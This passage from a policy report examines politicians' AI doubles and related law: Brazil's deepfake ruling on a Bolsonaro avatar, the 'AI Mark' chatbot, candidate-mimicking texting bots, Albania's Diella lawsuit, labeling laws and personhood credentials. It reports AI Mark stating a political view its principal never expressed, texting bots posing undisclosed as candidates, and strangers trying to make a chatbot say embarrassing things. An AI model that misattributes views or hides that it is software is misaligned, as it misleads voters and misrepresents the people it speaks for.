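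The Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which runs Brazil's elections and judges disputes about them, had its own rule on such videos. Article 9-C of its advertising rules bans digitally generated or manipulated audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictitious, to harm or favor a candidacy. The text calls this a "deep fake" and applies the ban "even with authorization". A breach counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media.

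This definition is much broader than the usual one because it doesn't require deception. A candidate who openly used an AI copy of himself could break the rule.

A separate article allows other synthetic content in campaign advertising if the campaign clearly labels it as synthetic and names the technology used. The court tightened its rules in March 2026 (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bans publishing new AI content that shows a candidate or public figure, even if labeled, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. It also lets a judge shift the burden of proof when manipulation is too hard for the complainant to demonstrate. The person responsible must then show how and at what stages they used AI, and that the information is true.

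Earlier in 2026, the court had read the deepfake ban strictly. In TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), it upheld a R$15,000 fine on a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza who had posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo seemed to endorse him. The court held that the ban was "objective", so nobody had to prove that the video could mislead voters.

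On that reading, the Bolsonaro avatar looked illegal because it was synthetic, reproduced a living man's face and voice, and supported a candidate. But Flávio's lawyers had discussed the risks and concluded that it complied with the rules, according to aRede's *Campanha de Flávio descarta punição por IA de Bolsonaro em convenção* (2026). O Globo reported that the campaign thought the disclosure was enough.

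They had some reason for optimism. Kassio Nunes Marques, the TSE's president and a Bolsonaro appointee to the Supreme Court, told a newspaper that campaigns may use AI but not "to harm someone." He declined to discuss the case, and he didn't mention that the rule also bans deepfakes that favor a candidate.

### The 4–3 ruling

The day after the convention, a federation of President Lula's Workers' Party and two allied parties complained to the TSE that the video was early election advertising and broke the deepfake ban, and asked the court to have it taken down. Flávio's lawyers answered that the video contained no request for votes. They called the avatar a "technological puppet" with clear AI watermarks, no different from the paper dolls and masks that campaigns have always used.

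Three members of the TSE thought Moraes was interfering in a matter for the electoral court, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026).

On September 1 the TSE ruled for Flávio by four votes to three. It held by five votes to two that the deepfake ban covers only electoral advertising, and the majority found that the video was not advertising. Nunes Marques, who wrote the winning opinion, reasoned that the convention was an event for party members and that the avatar did not explicitly ask for votes, according to TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026). The convention also took place before the official campaign began.

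The party had streamed the convention publicly online, but a 4–3 majority decided that streaming doesn't automatically turn an endorsement into early advertising. Courts must look at the endorsement's content, language, audience and context (Meio News, *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular*, 2026).

The three dissenters, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha, replied that even if the video was lawful inside the convention, it stopped being lawful once the party streamed it on social media. Their argument seems better, because a party that wants to reach only its members doesn't need to broadcast to the whole country, and the avatar's request that people welcome Flávio as a candidate would make sense to any voter.

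The court also set a test for future cases. According to Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha* (2026), content is an illegal deepfake only if it meets three conditions:

- It is synthetic.
- It is realistic enough to confuse voters.
- It creates or alters the image or voice of a person, whether living, dead or fictitious.

Stylized avatars, drawings and caricatures that don't look real are therefore allowed, as are ordinary improvements to picture or sound. Cueva would have ignored realism and asked only whether synthetic content was meant to help or harm a candidacy, which was consistent with the Fortaleza judgment he had also written. Azevedo Marques thought the existing rule already banned deepfakes broadly.

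If Flávio's campaign had put the same 46 seconds in a television advertisement in September, the advertisement would probably have been illegal because the avatar's face and voice were realistic. The avatar's opening statement makes this less certain. Terra says the test is whether the content could confuse voters, and a campaign could argue that an avatar that announces itself confuses nobody. Meio News describes the test as whether the content is realistic enough to simulate a real recording, in which case the announcement wouldn't help. Meio News's version fits better with a rule that bans deepfakes even when the person has consented.

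A cartoon Bolsonaro could have read the same script legally. Allowing this makes sense if the aim is to stop voters from mistaking a synthetic video for a recording. But a cartoon can be almost as effective as a lifelike face at making voters wrongly believe that Bolsonaro approved the words.

The main question for Moraes was whether Bolsonaro had agreed, but consent makes no difference under the TSE's rule. Oddly, an advertisement can be illegal for using a labeled copy that the candidate approved, even though it was legal for a party convention to use a copy that the person it depicts denies approving.

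The TSE does act against more familiar fakes. In August, André Mendonça ordered the removal of a video that falsely showed Flávio with the banker Daniel Vorcaro, according to OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Orders Removal of AI-Generated Deepfake Targeting Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Mendonça later voted with the majority. No later ruling appears to have changed the September test.

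### AI Mark, a British MP's voice double

The Bolsonaro avatar delivered one fixed speech. In August 2025, Mark Sewards, the Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley, tried a more ambitious stand-in called AI Mark, a chatbot that answers constituents in his voice. He had received more than 6,000 messages in his first three months in Parliament, about 65 a day, according to Miller's *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*. Neural Voice, a startup in his constituency, offered to build a copy that could take questions while his office was closed.

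In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, Sewards describes how AI Mark was made. Its makers started with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it his positions, his speeches and his usual answers to casework questions (requests for help with problems such as housing). He spent about two hours recording his voice. He later thought he had sounded too posh, and some callers found AI Mark a bit angry when it didn't know an answer.

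A PoliticsHome reporter talked to AI Mark for an hour on the day it launched (*I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, 2025). It mostly kept to the Labour Party's line on policy, and it refused to write a speech for Parliament or name a favorite former prime minister. But it wrote a poem about Nigel Farage, who leads the rival party Reform UK. It also gave relationship advice and wrote a Tinder profile for Sewards, who is married with children.

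The copy also told the reporter that the Iraq war had divided Labour and damaged public trust. Sewards had never spoken publicly about Iraq, and said the copy was drawing on his policy positions and other answers he had supplied. This was a more serious mistake than the dating profile, because a plausible answer can become part of a politician's record. The view is common in his party, so a voter would have had no reason to doubt that it was his.

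Miller, who tested the copy for The Washington Post, found no such missteps, though it was clunky and evasive. When he asked which issues mattered most to Sewards's constituents, it said it didn't have that information.

Sewards told PoliticsHome he would tighten the limits. In a later account, he said this was difficult because looser limits made conversations more useful but also made it easier to get embarrassing answers. Some people spent hours trying to break the copy, including one person in Ukraine who wanted it to endorse a repressive regime. After thousands of conversations, Sewards made the limits so strict that AI Mark responded only to key phrases. He admits that by then it was hard to tell AI Mark from an ordinary chatbot.

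People could talk to AI Mark only by recording their voices, and the system sent the recordings to Sewards's office. Sewards could then check what AI Mark had said and follow up on real problems. His office also held recordings of people talking about their politics and perhaps their housing or health. It is unclear how long the office or Neural Voice kept them.

Sewards read every transcript so that he wouldn't miss a constituent's question. This made AI Mark safer but defeated much of its purpose, since it "didn't save any time", he says. He still thinks such a copy could work alongside a team of caseworkers, but only after a lot of refinement.

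GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, and a current model would probably handle jokes and unusual requests better. If Sewards had never given an opinion on the Iraq war, its answer about his view would still be a guess, unless its makers had trained it to reply that his opinion was unknown.

### Bots that text like the candidate

In the United States, campaigns for the 2026 midterm elections used a less visible kind of copy, the text-message bot. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that several companies train bots to sound like candidates and exchange text messages with thousands of voters at once. A person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the bot takes over when the voter replies. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells the service, compares his bots to "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". It is unclear how many campaigns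 used such bots, or how often a bot claimed to be the candidate rather than a member of the campaign.

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another seller, says 5–10% of people respond to its texts and 10–20% of those exchange ten or more messages. At those rates, a campaign that texts 10,000 people would get replies from 500 to 1,000 of them, and 50 to 200 would exchange ten or more messages. The bots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use this to shape later messages.

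Whether voters must be told they are talking to an AI depends on where they live. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule in July 2026. Elsewhere, disclosure may be up to the campaign. Santalucia says clients avoid publicity partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. Campaigns worried about that reaction have a reason to keep any disclosure brief.

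| Stand-in | Can voters reply? | What voters are told | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsonaro avatar | No | It is an AI simulation of him | Who wrote the speech and whether he approved it |
| AI Mark | Yes, by voice | It is an AI service that passes messages to his team | Which answers reflect views Sewards has actually expressed |
| US texting bots | Yes, by text | Depends on the state and the campaign | Whether software is replying, and how the campaign will use their answers |

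AI Mark's introduction was confusing, despite the "AI" in its name. Miller reports that it greeted callers with "Hi, I'm AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley". The copy was not an MP, and a constituent could easily have taken its answers for official statements. When asked directly, it said it was no substitute for direct contact with Sewards.

### More access, or a show of attention?

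Supporters of these copies say they let more people reach a politician. Jeremy Smith, the head of Neural Voice, argues that politicians have been out of reach for too long because there are only so many hours in a day. A copy can answer at midnight, and Carroll says his bots reply within 30 seconds in any language. That could help a voter who works nights or speaks little English. Some of Sewards's constituents used AI Mark to ask about potholes, streetlights and housing.

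The usage figures don't prove much, though. Sewards says most of AI Mark's traffic came from social media, and many of those visitors were journalists or strangers trying to trip it up. He hasn't published how many constituents used it, how many got a problem fixed, or whether they waited less than people who emailed. The figures on texting come from companies that sell it, and a long conversation may mean the voter was interested, lonely or trying to make the bot say something silly.

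Critics say that a copy only pretends to pay attention. One person told Sewards that AI Mark made him "even more inaccessible" to constituents. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who gets up to five political texts a day, told NPR that even if an AI seems to give her good information, she has "no idea who's on the other side". Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, considers it unethical to use generative AI to talk to voters. He says a disclaimer would make it a lot better but would defeat the purpose of the texts. Justice has an interest in this view because he sells a competing service that relies on people. No one has reliably measured how many voters feel deceived when they learn they were talking to an AI.

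Politicians have also long relied on other people to communicate with voters. Staff answer most letters to a busy politician, and voters who get texts from a volunteer don't have the candidate's attention either. If a bot correctly answers a question about a tax proposal, the voter may not care who wrote the answer.

But a volunteer who gives her own name doesn't make voters think the candidate is listening, as a bot that writes like the candidate might. A plain chatbot can also do the most useful work, such as explaining how to report a pothole, without the candidate's likeness. Brazil's election rules make roughly this distinction. According to a summary by TRE-MT, the regional electoral court in the state of Mato Grosso, campaigns may use chatbots and avatars with a warning, but may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. A candidate could therefore offer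 voters a chatbot about her policies, but not one that answers as if it were her.

That rule would have banned AI Mark from a campaign even though Sewards approved it, which seems too strict when the person being copied reads the transcripts. A constituent who told AI Mark about a broken streetlight still reached Sewards, but with a delay. Santalucia says of his texting bots that "we're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". But if the software only stores a voter's worries in a database for the next round of messages, the candidate may never hear them.

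## Likeness and disclosure law: what consent and labels settle

Brazil's deepfake ban applies only to election campaigns. Elsewhere, more general laws limit what people can do with someone else's likeness. Some give people a right over their own face and voice, so anyone who copies either needs permission. Others regulate the contract in which a person gives that permission. Labeling laws require people to disclose that media is synthetic, and mostly don't address permission.

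A dispute in Albania is a good test of these laws because the woman whose face and voice the government used had agreed to a digital copy. She and the government disagree about what that agreement covered.

### The actor who became a minister

Anila Bisha, a film and theatre actor, lent her face and voice to Diella, a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026) describes how she stood and talked for hours so that the makers could record every movement of her mouth. Within a few months Diella had handled nearly a million interactions, and people congratulated Bisha on it.

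On September 11, 2025, Bisha was at home watching Prime Minister Edi Rama present his new cabinet when she saw Diella, an avatar that looked like her, among the ministers. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Rama had put Diella in charge of public procurement and promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible". A week later, the avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. In October, Rama told a conference in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, one for each of his members of parliament.

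Most public information about the contract comes from Bisha's side. According to her court filing, she signed it in December 2024, and it covered the use of her image and voice for the e-Albania chatbot for one year. *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation*, from the small regional news site Himara.gr, names the other party as a company called Aleat and gives the end date as December 31, 2025. Bisha also says the contract obliged state institutions to protect her image and voice as personal data, according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026). The government denies misusing her likeness and calls the lawsuit "nonsense", but its statements to reporters in February 2026 don't explain how it interprets the contract.

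If Bisha's account is right, the government broke the contract's purpose limit in September 2025 and its time limit the following January. The time limit should be easier to enforce. The government could argue that the minister is the same assistant with a new title, since both have the same name, face and voice, but it can't easily argue that a one-year contract lasted longer than a year. Bytyci and Goga (2026) report in *Albanian actor sues government for using her image as "AI minister"* that Diella's picture was still in the front row of the cabinet list on the government's website in February 2026.

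That month Bisha asked an administrative court in Tirana to stop the government from using her likeness until a final ruling. She named the Council of Ministers, the state's information technology agency, Rama and a company that Tirana Times calls Apel. She bases her claim on a violation of her personal data, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that Albanian law follows EU data protection standards and that any use beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach.

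She is seeking €1 million in damages. Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, calls this reasonable because state institutions can face penalties of up to €21 million for data violations. That comparison is weak, since a maximum penalty doesn't show how much harm she suffered.

On February 23 the court refused to suspend the use of her likeness. AFP reported that Roshi would file the main lawsuit within days. The refusal did not settle whether the government had acted lawfully, and it is unclear whether any court has ruled on that since.

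In a separate case, 39 opposition lawmakers asked Albania's Constitutional Court to overturn the presidential decrees behind Diella's appointment. The court rejected their request by a majority on October 8, 2026. It held that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers or accountability, as reported in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). It also found that the lawmakers lacked standing to bring a dispute between state powers, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) adds that, in the court's view, the decrees created no new ministry.

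The government might use that ruling to argue that Diella is still only an assistant. But Bisha objects to appearing as a politician, whatever powers Diella has. Strangers call her "Minister Diella", and she says people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too.

Unlike the other copies, Diella never claims to be the person whose likeness it uses or to speak for her, so it isn't a stand-in for Bisha in the sense used here. Bisha still lost control of her likeness, though no one had to believe she was the one talking. Mark Marku, who teaches journalism at the University of Tirana, told Shehu, "Together with the image, you do not sell your personality."

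### A right over one's own face and voice

Denmark's government published a draft change to its Copyright Act in July 2025. Anyone who wanted to publicly share a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice would need that person's consent. The right would belong to everybody, famous or not, and last until 50 years after death. Satire and parody would generally remain legal. People could have unauthorized imitations taken down and claim compensation under ordinary Danish law. The government planned for the change to take effect on March 31, 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament has passed it.

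Members of the US Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act in April 2025. The bill would create a federal right to control digital replicas, which it defines as highly realistic computer-made versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. It will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass it before the term ends in January 2027.

Under the bill, a living adult could license a replica for at most ten years at a time. The license would have to be in writing, be signed by the person or an authorized representative, and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A license for a minor could last at most five years and would end when the minor turned 18. Contracts under a union agreement that covers replicas could follow that agreement's terms instead. After death, the right would pass to heirs for ten years. They could renew it for as long as they kept using the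 likeness publicly, up to 70 years after the death.

Under the bill, someone who knowingly published an unauthorized replica would owe at least $5,000 per work. For a company that isn't an online service, the minimum would be $25,000. The victim could instead claim actual losses plus the publisher's profits if the total were higher. The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary and parody, within limits. A disclaimer is no defense, so a company that used an actor's face without permission would still be liable even if it labeled the video as AI.

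Bisha's contract, as she describes it, would meet the bill's requirements for a license to run the e-Albania assistant, because it was in writing, lasted one year and named one use. It would not cover the minister. If a private company had done the same thing in the United States after the bill became law, she would probably have a good claim. The Danish draft would lead to a similar result, because the government showed the minister to the public and Bisha had consented only to the assistant.

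A US lawsuit raises the same issue in advertising. A lifestyle influencer agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY, then accused it of making and posting a deepfake video in which she appeared partially nude, according to Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake*. If her allegations are true, the video would look legitimate to customers because a company ordinarily publishes images of its brand ambassadors, and they couldn't have known from the video what she had agreed to.

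A right over likeness is most useful when the permission is narrow and written down. If Bisha had signed a form allowing "any government use", the license might have been too vague to be valid under the NO FAKES Act. The Danish draft sets no such test for consent, so a court would have to work out what she meant to allow.

### Rules for the contract

California's AB 2602, in force since January 1, 2025, deals directly with vague permission. It covers contracts for personal or professional services, such as an actor's contract with a studio. A clause that allows a digital replica is unenforceable for new performances if all of the following are true:

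- The replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The clause has no reasonably specific description of how the other party will use it.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union protected the person in the way the law requires.

Representation by a lawyer counts only if the lawyer negotiated the replica rights and the commercial terms are set out clearly in a contract the person signed or initialed. For union representation to count, the union's agreement must expressly cover digital replicas. The law also allows a contract to omit the description if the use fits the rest of the contract and the basic character of the original recording.

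Suppose an actor without a lawyer or union to represent her signs a contract for one film, and a clause allows the studio to use her digital double "in any media, for any purpose". The studio can't rely on that clause to put the double in a sequel in place of her own performance. If a lawyer had negotiated the same clause for her and the terms were clear, it could be enforceable, however broad it was.

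AB 2602 protects people from signing away their likeness by accident, but it doesn't stop them from doing so deliberately, and it sets no maximum period. A contract clause that violates it is unenforceable, but the law imposes no fines. The actor may have other claims, for example under California's older law against using a person's likeness in advertising without consent.

AB 2602 would have done little for Bisha. The law deals with contracts that aren't specific enough, but she says hers was specific and the government ignored it. It is also unclear whether an online assistant that helps people obtain documents replaces work an actor would otherwise have done in person.

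The law would be more useful for the executives and doctors who now lend their likenesses to companies. A doctor whose employment contract lets a hospital "use her digital likeness" could argue that the clause didn't permit an avatar to read patients' messages in her place. But the law doesn't cover what patients should be told, because it governs only the contract between the doctor and the hospital.

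### Duties to label

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. If a system talks to people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The provider of a system that generates text, sound, images or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though a less intrusive disclosure is enough for an evidently artistic or satirical work.

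The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, gave providers whose systems were on the market before August 2 until December 2 to add the machine-readable marks. The duty to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes took effect in August as planned.

The EU AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A company that uses its chief executive's AI double in a realistic video must label it even if the executive approved it. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than when a person first sees or hears the content. In the EU, Sam Sidhu's late disclosure to investors would probably have broken this rule. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

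China's labeling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, go further in tracking content after it is made. Providers must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a notice on a video's opening frame, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider and gives the content a reference number. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labeling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

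Platforms then check uploads. If the hidden label is there, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the uploader declares the content to be AI-made, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds traces of AI, it labels the upload as suspected AI-generated content. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, but leave penalties to other laws.

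Separate Chinese rules from 2023 require services that edit faces or voices to prompt their users to notify the person depicted and get that person's specific consent. The prompt doesn't verify that the user did so, and a fraudster can click through it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must do what | What counts as consent | How long it lasts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish bill | Unclear whether passed | Anyone who publishes a realistic imitation needs consent | The person's agreement, in no set form | Right lasts until 50 years after death | Removal and compensation |
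| NO FAKES Act | A bill that lapses in January 2027 unless passed | Anyone who publishes a replica needs permission | A signed, reasonably specific license | License up to 10 years; right up to 70 years after death | At least $5,000 or $25,000 per work for most defendants |
| California AB 2602 | In force | Hirers need a specific clause, or a lawyer or union on the other side | A contract that meets those conditions | No limit | The clause is unenforceable |
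| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force | Providers mark output; deployers disclose deepfakes | Not part of the rule | Not applicable | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China's labeling rules | In force | Providers, platforms and users label content | Covered by separate rules | Not applicable | Set by other laws |

Labeling laws would do almost nothing for Bisha. Rama introduced Diella as an AI from the beginning, and the avatar told parliament, "I am not here to replace people, but to help them." A permanent "AI-generated" notice under the avatar's face would have been accurate but would not have changed her complaint.

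### What an employee can check during a call

These laws do little to help the finance employee from the first section while she is on a video call with what looks like the chief executive asking for a payment.

Suppose the chief executive has licensed an AI copy under a contract that would satisfy the NO FAKES Act. The bill wouldn't require her or the software company to publish the license or give employees a way to look it up. Even if the employee had a copy, it would show only that an authorized stand-in exists, not whether the caller is that stand-in or a thief's deepfake.

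A court can decide later whether a stand-in was authorized, because it can order people to produce the contract, hear witnesses and examine computer records. But that takes time, and the Arup employee made 15 transfers in a week. Bisha knew who was using her face and had a contract to rely on, but she still couldn't get a court to suspend the use while the case went on.

Legal remedies also work best against people a court can find. A judge could order the Albanian government to pay, but Arup's fraudsters had no known address or assets. Owing another $5,000 for an unauthorized replica would probably not deter people who steal on that scale. The Danish draft might not cover their video call, because it applies to imitations made available to the public and they showed theirs to one employee.

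An employee can see a label during the call, which is an advantage over a lawsuit. But the owner of an authorized copy labels it to obey the law, while a thief who wants to pass as the live executive leaves the label off his deepfake. The real executive has no label either, so an employee who sees none can't tell whether she is talking to her boss or to a thief, the distinction that matters most to her.

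If every AI video an employee has seen at work was labeled, she might be more likely to believe that an unlabeled fake is real.

### The case for labels

Defenders of labels can fairly say that nobody expects thieves to obey a labeling law. Most synthetic media comes from people who aren't trying to steal anything, and labels stop them from misleading others by accident. An analyst who knows from the start that she is hearing a bank's AI clone can decide how much weight to give its confident tone. An employee who knows she is talking to a copy of her boss can check an important answer before acting on it.

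Labels could also reduce false alarms from detection software. In the earlier example, a company received 990 authorized synthetic messages and 10 fraudulent ones a month, so only 1% of a perfect detector's alarms were frauds. If every authorized message carried a label and no fraudulent one did, the company could check only unlabeled messages, and the detector would flag only the 10 frauds.

This is the best argument for labels, but it depends heavily on people keeping labels on authorized messages and fraudsters not adding them to fake ones. If one authorized message in ten loses its label, perhaps because a colleague forwards a screen recording that cuts it off, the detector flags 99 harmless messages along with the 10 frauds. If half the fraudsters also add labels claiming to be the authorized copy, the detector misses their messages.

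| Who labels | Unlabeled synthetic messages | Frauds among them | Chance that an alarm means fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authorized copies, no fraudsters | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 90% of authorized messages, no fraudsters | 109 | 10 | 9% |
| 90% of authorized messages, half of fraudsters | 104 | 5 | 5% |

The numbers are invented and based on a detector that catches every synthetic message, whereas real detectors miss some. The middle row is still much better than the 1% the company started with. A company that consistently labels its own copies, and tells its staff that it does, would benefit somewhat even if the law were imperfect.

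The last row shows the more serious weakness, which is that a visible label is easy to copy because it is only a few words on a screen. China bans forged labels, but a ban doesn't help the employee recognize one. The hidden labels are harder for an ordinary person to fake, and under the Chinese rules they could help police find out which company's software made a video, but they don't identify the person who authorized the message. The same commercial service could make both the chief executive's approved copy and a thief's imitation of her, and both files would name the same provider.

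## Personhood credentials: proving that a human is present

Thieves don't put labels on their synthetic videos, so some researchers would instead give real people a form of proof that AI software can't get for itself. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a digital credential that shows its holder is a real and unique person without revealing which person. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organizations. They worried mainly about one person running thousands of fake accounts, which is a different problem from a thief imitating a chief executive.

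### One check, one credential

Suppose a provincial government issues the credentials, and a resident, Ana, applies with her passport. The government checks that nobody has already used that passport to get a credential. Ana's phone then creates a pair of keys. The government adds her public key to a list of valid keys, and the secret key stays on her phone. The government can record that someone has used her passport number without recording which key she received. Any website can then ask her phone to prove that it holds a secret key matching some key on the list.

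An issuer could also recognize people by their fingerprints or irises, or have existing holders vouch for new ones. Vouching is weaker, because someone with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

The proposal assumes that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break modern cryptography. The attack on the HAWK signature scheme makes the second assumption look less safe than it did in 2024.

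Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one would have too much power. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, so Ana could open three accounts on a website that accepts credentials from three issuers. They accept this because three accounts do far less harm than 3,000.

### Proving that you hold a key without showing it

Ana's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. A version of a standard illustration shows how this can work.

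Imagine a club with 1,000 members and a ring-shaped corridor. A locked door blocks the corridor at the point farthest from the entrance. Each member has a differently shaped key, but every key opens the door. A masked visitor wants to prove to the guard that she is a member. While he looks away, she walks in by the left or the right side. He then calls out which side she should come back from.

If she has a key, she can always do as he asks, by going through the door if necessary. If she doesn't, she can do it only when she happens to have picked that side, so:

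chance of passing n rounds without a key = (1/2)ⁿ

After 20 rounds, someone without a key has about a one in a million chance of having passed every round. The guard can be almost certain that she is a member, but he never saw her key, so he doesn't know which of the 1,000 members she is. Ana's phone gives a website the same kind of proof using arithmetic. The issuer's list of public keys replaces the membership, and the website learns only that she holds a secret key matching one on the list.

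### A separate pseudonym for each site

If a website learned only that some member was visiting, Ana could open 500 accounts. Her phone therefore also computes a code, called a nullifier, from her secret key and the website's name. The website can't work backwards from the code to the key. The proof has to cover the code as well, or Ana could invent a new one each time. With shortened, made-up codes, two people might appear like this:

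| Holder | Code at a discussion forum | Code at a dating site |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4F2 | 9C7 |
| Ben | D10 | 3A8 |

If Ana tries to open a second account at the forum, her phone produces 4F2 again and the forum refuses. If the forum bans 4F2, she can't return under a new name. But the forum and the dating site can't tell from the codes that 4F2 and 9C7 belong to the same person, even if they pool their records with the issuer's.

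This protects only the credential. The two sites can still recognize her by details of her web browser, or by her email address if she gives both the same one.

### Lending, theft and AI agents

The mathematics shows that someone has Ana's secret key, but that person could be her brother or a thief. Adler and colleagues also expect "authentication farms" to appear if websites set no limits. People would verify accounts one after another and hand them to bots, much as workers already solve CAPTCHAs for bots for a fraction of a cent each.

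The main proposed remedies are limits on how often a credential works at each site, short expiry dates and repeated checks that the original holder still has it, but repeated checks are hard to carry out privately. An issuer that keeps no link between Ana and her key also can't tell which key to cancel when she loses her phone. It could give her backup codes, or make credentials expire quickly so that she only has to wait for the next one. If it replaced lost credentials too readily, people could collect several.

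The proposal would still allow AI on the internet. Adler and colleagues describe an imaginary marketplace, TradeHub, where people's AI assistants post listings and negotiate. Fraudsters start running assistants for sellers who don't exist. With personhood credentials, an assistant could prove that it represents a real person. If the assistant caused harm and that person ignored it, TradeHub could suspend their credential.

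A buyer would then know that someone has something to lose, but not who that person is. If the assistant breaks a promise, the buyer has to identify its principal to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't make this possible, and that a fuller system for checking agents and their principals will probably be necessary.

### What the finance employee would learn

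Another of their imaginary companies, Likeness Labs, makes interactive video avatars for influencers. Abusers use the service to copy other people, and open new accounts whenever the company suspends them. With personhood credentials, the company could limit the number of avatars per person and keep out anyone it had caught. But it couldn't use the credential to check that a customer was copying her own face, because the credential is designed not to reveal who she is. An abuser could therefore still make a first attempt, which might be enough to do harm.

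The same gap appears if the finance employee from the first section asks the caller for a personhood credential:

| What is on the call | Can it pass? | What the employee still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | Yes, if she has a credential | That she is the chief executive |
| Her authorized copy | Only if a person lets it use a credential | Whom it speaks for and what it may do |
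| A fraudster wearing a live deepfake | Yes, with his own credential | That the face isn't his |
| An old recording | Yes, if whoever plays it has a credential | That nobody on the screen is live |

A fraudster is a real and unique person, so he qualifies for a personhood credential. Checking it could even help him if an employee takes "verified human" to mean "verified chief executive".

Personhood credentials would have made the Arup fraud somewhat harder. The employee recalled four to six colleagues on the video call, all of them fake. If the meeting software had required a credential from every participant, one fraudster could not have passed as all of them. The group would have needed up to six credentials, but it could have used its members' own or borrowed some.

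The credential also does not show that its holder approved a particular sentence. The real chief executive could pass the check at the start of a call and then let her AI copy finish it. To rely on the copy, the employee would need a different credential, one that names the person the copy represents and lists what the copy may do.

Personhood credentials would be better used to protect a stand-in from its users, who would have to present them. Strangers spent hours trying to make Mark Sewards's voice double say something embarrassing. With credentials, he could have limited each person to 20 minutes a day without asking for anyone's name.

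### What 23 people wanted

For *Personhood Credentials*, Ide and Sharma (2025) interviewed 23 possible users in October 2024, for about an hour and a half each, about what they thought of the idea. Ten lived in the United States, twelve in the UK or the EU and one in New Zealand. Participants watched a short explanatory video and then discussed six uses: banking, healthcare, social media, AI chat apps, government websites and employment background checks. They also sketched designs and filled in a survey.

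Of the participants, 87% had at least a bachelor's degree and 65% had a background in technology, so the study is better evidence of why people might support or oppose these credentials than of how many hold each view. People with less technical experience might find the credentials harder to use.

Participants mostly preferred to get a credential by showing government ID, except for social media and AI chat apps. For AI chat apps, their first choice was a phone number, followed by an iris scan. A phone number is convenient, but it can't limit each person to one credential because one person can easily get several numbers.

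Most participants trusted governments more than other issuers, with nonprofits second. Some accepted private companies as issuers for social media and chat apps. One participant said a government credential for social media would add "another layer of surveillance", while others wanted one official issuer for everything. These differences support Adler and colleagues' case for letting people choose among issuers, since the same person may trust the government with her bank account but not her political posts.

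The privacy guarantees didn't persuade everyone. One woman who had heard about iris scans said she would stay with email because she knew what information the company kept. Her caution is reasonable because she can't check a zero-knowledge proof herself, and Adler and colleagues list as an open question how people who aren't cryptography experts could confirm that an issuer keeps its promises.

Participants also foresaw people lending or stealing credentials. One pointed out that a relative who helps someone set up a credential might keep access to it. Several suggested repeated face or fingerprint checks, but these would require the system to keep some biometric data, which other participants didn't want.

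None of the six uses involved an AI copy of a person. A useful follow-up study would test whether employees are more likely to obey a deepfaked colleague with a "verified human" badge than one without.

### World ID, the largest attempt

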